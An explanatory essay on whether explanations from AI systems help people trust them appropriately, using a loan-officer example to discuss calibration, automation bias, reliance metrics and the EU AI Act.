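# Do explanations make people trust AI systems as much as they deserve?

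## What do trust, calibration and explanation mean here?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to show people why a system produced a particular output. Interest in it grew as banks, hospitals and employers began to use machine-learning models for advice, because even the engineers who build these models often find their workings hard to understand. Part of the field's appeal was the claim that people who see why a system gave its answer will trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Many experiments have tried to test this claim, but their results are easy to misread because researchers use the word "trust" for several different things.

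Suppose a loan officer uses a model that learned from the bank's past loans. For each application, the model recommends approval or refusal, sometimes with a short explanation. The officer reads the file and the recommendation, then decides. The recommendation is right if the model recommends approving someone who would repay or refusing someone who would not. Explanations also matter legally in lending. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) point out in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that US law requires lenders to give reasons when they turn an applicant down, and European law gives people a limited right to information about the logic of significant automated decisions.

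### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on people who supervise machines, such as pilots and plant operators. The paper defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust is an issue for the loan officer only because a wrong recommendation could put a bad loan on her record or send a good customer elsewhere.

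Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, while other writers had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the risky behaviour itself. They borrowed a scheme from psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour in this scheme, which here means whether the officer follows, adjusts or rejects the recommendation. Separating trust from reliance has a practical purpose. Reliance also depends on things like deadlines, workload and the officer's confidence in her own judgement, so anyone who calls it "trust" will count their effects as trust too.

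Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Lee and See used "trustworthy" for automation that performs efficiently and reliably. That definition is enough for an autopilot but seems too narrow for a lending model. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate performance from morality and note that a system can be reliable yet unethical. So a lending model's trustworthiness includes both its reliability (how often, and in which cases, its output is correct) and its fairness.

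How much trust a system deserves, how much a person trusts it and how much she relies on it can each change without the others. Suppose the bank's supplier updates the model, and the new version is worse at judging self-employed applicants. The system now deserves less trust, but the officer hasn't heard about the update, so she trusts and follows it as before. Or suppose the model stays the same, but a colleague tells her about a terrible loan it recommended. She trusts it less, but may rely on it just as much because sixty files are waiting and every override means writing a memo. She may also think highly of the model and still decide a case herself because she is surer of her own judgement. Lee and See report a similar interplay between trust and self-confidence among operators, who tended to prefer manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the machine was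 low.

There is some evidence that how much people say they trust AI advice differs from how much they rely on it. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally after hearing from either. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. In the only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. This evidence is too thin to establish how large the gap usually is, but it is enough to show that a trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people did.

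Some philosophers, as Everett and colleagues summarise them, argue that real trust presupposes good will or a sense of obligation in whatever is trusted, so the loan officer can rely on her model, as she relies on her chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, people treat AI systems as things they can trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The loan officer's attitude matters for predicting what she will do, whether or not it meets the philosophers' definition of trust.

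### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Both cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted its automated navigation and failed to intervene when the system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of their potential benefit.

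Resolution, which is separate from calibration, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Imagine that half the bank's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and that the model is right for 95% of the salaried and 65% of the self-employed, or 80% overall. Trust is an attitude and does not come in percentages, but suppose for simplicity that it did. An officer who expects the model to be right 80% of the time for every applicant has good calibration overall but no resolution. Another officer expects 75% for the salaried and 45% for the self-employed. His trust is 20 points too low for both groups, but it has excellent resolution because it is 30 points lower for the self-employed, as is the model's accuracy.

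Lee and See add two kinds of specificity. Trust has temporal specificity when it rises and falls with the system's performance. The officer would need this to catch the bad update. Trust has functional specificity when it applies to particular parts or functions of the system instead of the whole.

The distinction matters because people can be well calibrated overall without explanations. If the bank put up a notice saying that the model is right 80% of the time, an officer who believed it would be well calibrated, but the notice would not help her find the one recommendation in five that is wrong. An explanation concerns a single output, so if it can add anything to the notice, it should help her judge whether that output is right. More recent papers tend to use "trust calibration" for both ideas. *Who Should I Trust* (2023), for example, treats successful decision-making as a matter of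 calibrating trust case by case, and *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) also places the problem at the level of the single prediction.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means following wrong advice, as when the officer refuses a sound applicant because the model recommended refusal. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is an action, not a feeling. They also use the term for handing a system a decision that it should not make at all.

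Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An officer who accepts every recommendation from a model that is 90% accurate will be right 90% of the time, which may well be more often than she would be on her own, but she will also accept all of its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe this kind of behaviour as mere compliance, because she has not distinguished good advice from bad.

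People can make both errors in the same session. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with the help of two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped (underreliance), and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right to begin with. These percentages have different bases, so they are only roughly comparable. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, underreliance rose to 64.5%.

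Automation bias causes some of these errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes it as a person's tendency to favour automated recommendations over their own judgement, even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. It produces errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it. The loan officer makes this error if she follows a recommendation to refuse an applicant over a debt that a bank statement in the same file shows he has paid off. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. She makes this error if she doesn't check the payslips because no fraud warning appeared, and so misses that they are forged.

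*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On the cases with wrong suggestions, the share that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports omission errors. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who had no software.

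*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls it weak automation bias when an officer doesn't look at the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when she sees it but follows the system anyway. The difference matters because an explanation that points to the bank statement helps only an officer who hasn't already read it.

### What the officer sees on the screen

In this literature, an explanation is information shown to a user about why the system gave a particular output. If the model recommends refusing a man a £5,000 loan, for example, the system could show the loan officer the reasons in several forms.

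A feature attribution scores each item in the file by how far it raised or lowered the output. Existing debts might score minus 7 and income plus 3. Two common methods are LIME, which runs many slightly altered copies of the application through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, and SHAP, which averages how much the prediction changes when an item is added to different combinations of the others. The officer sees only the resulting list or bar chart. One person Binns and colleagues interviewed saw a score of minus 7 for debts and accepted that debts were relevant, but thought the number was out of proportion.

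A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, the man would have got the loan if his income had been £2,000 higher. This kind of explanation is easy to understand and gives the applicant something to aim for, but it doesn't show how much income mattered compared with other factors, or whether some other change would also have worked.

An example-based explanation shows the officer a similar case from the data used to train the model, perhaps an earlier borrower with the same income and debts who defaulted. Binns and colleagues wrote one for Sarah, a car insurance customer who did not qualify for the cheapest premium. It cited Claire, a driver of similar age and habits who had an accident the following year. Several participants disliked this way of judging people because they thought Claire's bad luck proved nothing about Sarah.

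A written rationale is a few sentences of prose, like those a human analyst might put in a memo: the applicant's debts are high for his income, and a recent missed payment suggests strain. Language models write these easily, but the text may not report what actually produced the recommendation. The degree to which it does is called its faithfulness. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models present made-up content in the same fluent and often confident prose as their other content, which makes errors hard to spot.

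A confidence score differs from all of these because it contains no reasons. "Refuse, 70%" means that the system estimates a 70% chance that refusal is the correct answer. If the scores are sound, about 70 of every 100 recommendations with that score will be correct. Engineers call such scores calibrated, meaning that they match the system's accuracy, whereas trust calibration is about the officer's trust. *Who Should I Trust* points out that a prediction with low confidence can still be correct.

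### Bias and ordinary error

A system is biased if its outputs systematically disadvantage one group of people. Mistakes alone are not bias, since every model makes them. Automation bias is different because it is a habit of the user. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to the bank in a year, and the model is right for 95% of the men and 70% of the women. The table compares this model with one that is right for 90% of each group.

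| | Applicants | Wrong, uneven model | Wrong, even model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 40 | 80 |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Both models are right 900 times in 1,000, an accuracy of 90%. Women are a fifth of the applicants, but the uneven model makes three fifths of its errors on them.

The direction of the errors also matters. If the 60 mistakes are refusals of women who would have repaid, women lose loans they should have had, and the model is plainly biased against them. If they are approvals of women who later default, the accuracy gap is the same but the harm is different. A model with equal accuracy for both sexes can still be unfair. For example, it could be wrong about 10% of each sex, with all its errors about men being approvals and all its errors about women being refusals.

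The officer can't see this difference in a single file, because a wrong refusal of a woman looks the same whether it comes from the even model or the uneven one. In a batch of 20 files with the usual mix of 16 men and 4 women, the uneven model will make on average about one mistake about a man and one about a woman. These similar counts hide different error rates, about 1 in 16 for men and 1 in 4 for women. The officer may not even learn that a refusal was a mistake, because an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it.

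Her trust can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for particular groups. If she expects the uneven model to be right 90% of the time, she matches its overall accuracy, but she trusts it 5 points too little on men and 20 points too much on women. She lacks something close to what Lee and See call functional specificity. They had the parts and modes of a machine in mind, but the idea also applies to groups of applicants. She would have to trust the model less on women's files than on men's, and to do that she would need error rates broken down by sex.

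## Why were explanations expected to calibrate trust?

Explainable AI became an organised field largely through a US military programme. In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds US military research, asked researchers to propose machine-learning methods that people could understand. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA wanted end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. End users here are people who depend on a system's output, such as intelligence analysts who receive its recommendations. DARPA also wrote about future soldiers and their "machine partners" on the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

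Because DARPA wanted users to trust systems "appropriately", an explanation that leads the analyst to doubt a bad recommendation serves its goal as well as one that leads her to accept a good one. But *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers commonly describe the field's aim as increasing users' trust. A persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation would meet that aim.

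### The husky experiment

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, made an influential early argument for explanations. It describes a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME highlights sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it. The doctor knows a lot about flu, so she can judge whether these are good reasons and use that judgment to accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this would work if the explanations were faithful and intelligible.

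To see whether people could detect a bad model, they deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model classified the animal as a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and as a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the model's predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the model had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that led to the prediction,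 and answered the questions again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This suggests that the explanations helped the students work out what the model was doing, but it is much weaker evidence about calibration. The model was bad by design, so less trust was always the correct response, and explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same drop. To rule that out, the students would also have had to judge a good model. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The students also only reported their trust and made no decisions with the model's help.

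The experiment also didn't test whether explanations help people judge individual predictions. The model used snow both when it correctly recognised wolves and when it mistook the husky for one, so people couldn't use a highlighted patch of snow to tell which "wolf" answer was wrong.

Another test in the same paper did include a better model. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism correctly labeled 94% of the posts held back for testing, partly by using words like "Posting" that have nothing to do with either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second version without many of these words. It scored 88.6% on the same posts, but 69.0% on web pages about the two subjects, where the original scored 57.3%. Online workers who were not machine-learning experts compared explanations from both versions and were good at picking the one that would work better in the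 real world, even though it had the lower test score.

So explanations can direct trust towards the better of two models, although this test had no group that chose without them. But a loan officer has only one model and must judge its recommendations one at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues tested trust in single predictions only with simulated users. They labelled a quarter of the inputs untrustworthy and assumed that users would recognise and discount them, which a real person might fail to do.

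### Warranted trust

The husky experiment changed what people saw but not how good the model was. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so they propose measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If the officer's trust doesn't change, it was unwarranted.

Suppose she trusts the lending model because its screens look polished. Suppliers with large budgets may produce both good screens and good models, so she may often have the right amount of trust by luck. But she would trust a worse model just as much if the supplier put it behind the same screens. Her trust can therefore be calibrated without being warranted, because she has the right amount for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a similar distinction between warranted and appropriate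 trust.

Jacovi and colleagues also hold that people trust a system to do something specific, which they call a contract. A contract might be to give correct answers or to avoid discriminating. An explanation that helps the officer judge whether the model is correct may be useless for judging whether it discriminates.

They give an example of a model that is no better than a coin toss overall, but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose, for instance, that a lending model is right for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. A loan officer who knows only that the model is right half the time should ignore it. If explanations reveal the pattern, she can follow the model's recommendations for salaried applicants and do the opposite for self-employed ones. The model is no more accurate than before, but she can now predict when it will be right.

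According to Jacovi and colleagues, people gain trust from a model's reasoning only if they understand its true reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. Someone who doesn't know how to assess a borrower can't gain trust in a lending model this way, however simple the model is. She would have to base her trust on its track record or test results, and Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust.

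### From explanation to decision

Suppose the model recommends refusing a man because of a debt that he has already paid off. The explanation on the screen gives existing debts a score of minus 7. For it to save him from a wrong refusal, all of the following have to happen:

1. The explanation is faithful, so the debt really is what pushed the model towards refusal.
2. The officer reads it, although sixty files are waiting.
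3. She understands it. She takes minus 7 to mean that the debts counted heavily against him, not that he has seven of them.
4. She compares it with what she knows about lending and about this applicant.
5. She spots the fault, because a bank statement in the file shows that he has repaid the debt.
6. She trusts this recommendation less. If she assumes that the model must know something she doesn't, she won't.
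7. She changes her decision, even though an override means writing a memo.

Even if each of the seven steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The officer might still catch the mistake another way, for instance by reading the bank statement before she looks at the screen, but then the explanation would not have helped her catch it.

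The same steps must also preserve her trust when the recommendation is right. An officer who finds fault with every explanation will catch all the wrong refusals but also overturn many correct ones.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief, makes this condition exact. Call an explanation "sensible" if it looks sensible to the officer, and "odd" if it doesn't. Once she has seen a sensible one, the probability that the recommendation is right is:

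P(right | sensible) = P(sensible | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(sensible | right) × P(right) + P(sensible | wrong) × P(wrong)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(sensible | wrong) is how often explanations look sensible when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and its explanations look sensible 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The formula gives 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.18), which is 0.8. Reading a sensible-looking explanation therefore should not change the officer's prior belief that the recommendation has an 80% chance of being right.

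Now suppose explanations still look sensible in 90% of the right cases but only 30% of the wrong ones. A sensible explanation should raise her belief to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.06), or about 0.92. An odd one should lower it to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.14), or about 0.36. The table shows both situations for 1,000 recommendations, 800 right and 200 wrong.

| Explanations look sensible in | What the officer sees | Right | Wrong | Share right |
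|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of right, 90% of wrong cases | Sensible | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| | Odd | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 90% of right, 30% of wrong cases | Sensible | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| | Odd | 80 | 140 | 36% |

The difference between the two rates is therefore what matters. An explanation can be clear, detailed and faithful and still not help the officer judge whether the recommendation is right, if it looks just as good when the recommendation is wrong. The rates also depend on the reader, because an explanation that seems sensible to a trainee may seem odd to an experienced officer.

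In the more useful case, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officer should follow recommendations with sensible explanations and overturn those with odd ones. She would then be right 860 times in 1,000 instead of 800, though she would still accept 60 wrong recommendations and overturn 80 right ones. A smaller difference between explanations for right and wrong recommendations might not help her decide. If explanations looked sensible in 70% of the wrong cases, an odd one would lower her belief that the recommendation was right only to 0.57, and she would still do better to follow it unless she had time to investigate.

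Her average trust should not change either. In the more useful case, she gains resolution because her trust rises to 0.92 for 780 recommendations and falls to 0.36 for the other 220, but it still averages 0.8. If she was well calibrated overall and explanations raise her average trust, they have made her calibration worse. A general rise in trust is therefore not necessarily a success, although it may benefit people who trusted the model too little to begin with.

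In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, an image classifier labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME showed that the fretboard was responsible. They write that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier even if its top answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. The explanation may be good evidence about the classifier as a whole, just as the highlighted snow was good evidence against the wolf detector, but it gives no reason to believe that the guitar is electric.

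### What EU law expects of explanations

The European Union's AI Act relies on some of the same reasoning. It classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and "use it appropriately". The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how it performs for specific groups of people. That could give the loan officer separate error rates for men and women, which she cannot work out from her own files.

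Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of mentioning this bias explicitly. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, because an officer who knows she tends to over-rely on the model still doesn't know which refusal is wrong.

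Neither article states that explanations calibrate trust. But human oversight can correct a system's mistakes only if people who understand its limits and can interpret its output also know when to override it, which requires most of the seven steps above.

Article 86 lets someone who suffers a seriously adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), says that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant may be better placed than the officer to notice some faults, since he knows, for example, whether he has paid off a debt. But he sees only one decision, so he can hardly tell whether the model treats women worse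 than men.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The date for Article 86 remained 2 August 2026, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. However, the regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how useful the right will be until those rules apply.

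### The case against the assumption

The idea behind those duties may have fewer defenders by the time they apply. In February 2026, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues listed "Explanations Can Calibrate User Trust" as one of five false assumptions of the field in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with 49 authors. They are concerned with explanations that a separate method, such as LIME, produces after the fact for complex models, and not with models simple enough to understand directly.

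They mainly cite an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging what each one said, so merely having an explanation could increase overreliance. They also cite clinical evidence suggesting that fluent written rationales from GPT-4, a language model, have a similar effect, and research on automation bias showing how readily people defer to a system. An officer who reacts like this finds every explanation sensible, so the two rates in the formula become equal.

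Afroogh and colleagues also object on logical grounds. Methods like LIME describe a complex model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, they argue, the original wouldn't need explaining, and if it doesn't match, the explanation is incomplete or unfaithful. This argument seems too strong, because an incomplete explanation can still be evidence if it looks different when the model is wrong. LIME's partial account of the wolf detector was enough to show that it relied on snow.

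Some of Afroogh and colleagues' other evidence is about a different claim. They criticize explainable AI because detailed explanations can reduce trust by alerting people to a system's limitations, though they concede that this could also be a success. It would meet DARPA's original goal if the system deserved less trust. The experiment on overreliance is stronger evidence against explanations calibrating trust, but it shows only that they can fail to do so in some cases. Afroogh and colleagues also allow for explanations with safeguards, such as making users consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it.

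## How can one tell whether trust tracks reliability?

Researchers can easily measure a system's reliability in an experiment by choosing cases whose right answers they already know. Trust is harder to measure. Some researchers ask people how much they trust the system, and others count how often people follow its advice.

### Asking people

In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) put together a trust scale for users of explainable systems. People rate eight statements, most of them adapted from older questionnaires, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements include "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" and "I am wary of the [tool]". Others are about whether the tool works quickly, whether it does better than a novice and whether the person likes using it to make decisions.

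A high score on this scale doesn't mean that trust is well calibrated. One statement includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and a loan officer whose model is right 90% of the time ought to disagree. An average score of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. The scale can therefore show that one group trusts a system more than another does, but not whether either group trusts it the right amount. Researchers could instead ask the officer how many of the next 100 recommendations she expects to be right, and compare her answer with the model's accuracy. That would measure only her overall calibration, not whether she knows which recommendations to doubt.

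Hoffman and colleagues also object to the metaphor of calibration because it implies that trust is a single state that settles at one ideal value. People can trust a system with some tasks and distrust it with others. An officer who knows that the model is good on salaried applicants and poor on self-employed ones might strongly agree both that it works well and that she is wary of it. If researchers reverse her score for wariness and average it with the rest, she gets the same middling score as someone with no opinion.

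Some evidence suggests that trust and distrust in AI should be scored separately. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested the questionnaire that researchers most often use to measure trust in AI, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000. In the experiment, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. Their answers fit separate scores for trust and distrust, but not a single scale running from one to the other. Five of the questionnaire's 12 statements are about distrust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, criticises the common practice of reversing the scores for these five and adding them to the other seven.

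### Counting what people do

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement percentage, the share of final decisions that match the system's advice. The switch percentage covers only cases where the person disagreed with the system at first, and it is the share of these in which she changed to the system's answer. Both ignore whether the advice was right. As *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) points out, researchers have no agreed ideal rate of acceptance, so they often judge reliance by whether the advice was correct. This gives two error rates:

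- Overreliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Suppose three groups each decide 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. Group A sees only the advice and follows 70% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. Group B also sees explanations and follows 85% of both. Group C sees a different kind of explanation and follows 85% of the right recommendations but only 40% of the wrong ones. Because each case is yes-or-no, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer.

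| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 56 | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Agreement percentage | 70% | 85% | 76% |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 85% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Right advice followed minus wrong advice followed | 0 points | 0 points | 45 points |

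People in group B were just as likely to follow a wrong recommendation as a right one. They still got nine more cases right than group A, because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. A study that reported only accuracy would therefore make group B's explanations look like a success. If the AI had been right in only 50 cases, both groups would have got 50 right, and if it had been right in only 20, group B would have got 29 right and group A 38.

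Group C distinguished good advice from bad, but it did no better than the AI would have done alone. It rejected 24 recommendations, 12 wrong and 12 right, so its gains and losses cancelled out. A group beats the AI only if more than half of the recommendations it rejects are wrong.

A real experiment may have produced a pattern like group B's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the paper warns against reading these gains as evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

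### What people would have decided alone

The measure in the last row of the table has a weakness, because it can show a gap even when the AI's advice has no effect. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 60% of the time will match about 60% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, a gap of 20 points.

To separate influence from coincidence, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide each case before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two ratios:

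- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. They leave out cases where the advice merely confirms what the person already thought.

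Suppose the loan officer decides 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. Before she sees any advice, she is right in 60 and the model is right in 80. She and the model agree in 56 cases, 48 of them correctly, and she keeps her answer in all 56. They disagree in the other 44, of which the model is right in 32 and she is right in 12.

After seeing the advice, she switches to the model's answer in 27 of the 32 cases where the model is right, so her RAIR is 27 ÷ 32, or 84%. She also switches in 9 of the 12 cases where the model is wrong and keeps her own answer in the other 3, so her RSR is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. She ends up with 78 correct decisions.

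Either ratio is misleading without the other. Someone who always switched to the AI's answer would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature attributions, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

The overreliance rate also depends on what researchers divide by. The officer followed 17 of the model's 20 wrong recommendations, a rate of 85%. But in eight of those cases she had already made the same mistake. If researchers count only the 12 cases where the advice could have misled her, the rate is 75%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the nine harmful switches by all 44 disagreements, which gives 20%. All three figures describe the same behaviour, so overreliance rates from different studies are comparable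 only if the studies used the same formula.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. The table shows how many used each measure.

| Measure | Experiments (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement percentage | 8 |
| Switch percentage | 8 |

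These studies are probably among the more careful in the field, because the review left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even so, more of them measured overreliance than underreliance. Twenty used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

Twenty of the 22 also had people decide before and after seeing the advice. Deciding first changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people may become attached to their first answer, which could reduce overreliance but also make them slower to accept good advice. A real loan officer, by contrast, may see the recommendation as soon as she opens the file.

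### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

The officer made 78 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 she would have made by always following the model, which suggests she relies on it too little. But she also gave up a right answer in 9 of the 12 cases where the model was wrong, which suggests she relies on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that researchers have run into this contradiction in real experiments. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, reasons perfectly, and chooses in each case between the person's first answer and the AI's.

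Suppose the officer and the model disagree about 32 salaried applicants and 12 self-employed ones. The model is right about 29 of the salaried applicants but only 3 of the self-employed. An ideal decision-maker who knew how the model performed on each group would follow the model for the salaried applicants and the officer for the self-employed, and would get 29 + 9 = 38 of the 44 disagreements right. Adding the 48 cases where both were right from the start gives a total of 86 correct decisions.

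Guo and colleagues call this best achievable score the rational benchmark. They compare it with the rational baseline, the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Here that is the model, with 80 correct decisions. Combining the officer's judgement with the model's could therefore add at most six more.

The officer follows the model in 36 of the 44 disagreements. Guo and colleagues call this share, 82%, her reliance level. The ideal decision-maker follows the model in 32, or 73%, so the officer does rely on it slightly too much. But she also picks the wrong cases. She rejects its advice on four salaried applicants, and the model is right about all of them. She rejects it on four self-employed applicants as well, and is right about three. If she had used all eight rejections on self-employed applicants, she could have expected 84 correct decisions. Her shortfall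 of eight therefore has two parts:

- Reliance loss = 86 − 84 = 2 decisions, because she follows the model too often
- Discrimination loss = 84 − 78 = 6 decisions, because she follows it in the wrong cases

"Discrimination" here means telling cases apart, not bias against groups. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain of six, which gives 33% and 100%. Advice to trust the model a little less would therefore help the officer little. She needs help seeing that she should doubt it mainly on self-employed applicants.

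This method is also fairer to her than the overreliance rate, which counts every wrong recommendation she follows as a failure. Even the ideal decision-maker follows three wrong recommendations about salaried applicants, because nothing in the file distinguishes them from the 29 right ones.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved their results, and the original researchers suspected overreliance. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

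In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their answers to the AI's. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI together can do better than the AI alone.

The method's ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews, because treating each case as unique can give the ideal decision-maker the score of someone who already knows the answers. Guo and colleagues' main figures have this problem, but they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. They also assume a choice between two answers, so the method doesn't suit tasks that allow answers in between, such as estimating a house price. Finally, a discrimination loss doesn't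 show whether the officer misjudged the model or herself.

### Why people's answers and actions diverge

Researchers often measure trust with a single questionnaire at the end of a study, when people are thinking about the system as a whole, but people decide whether to rely on it case by case. This is another reason, besides workload and self-confidence, why trust and reliance may not match closely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in actual reliance.

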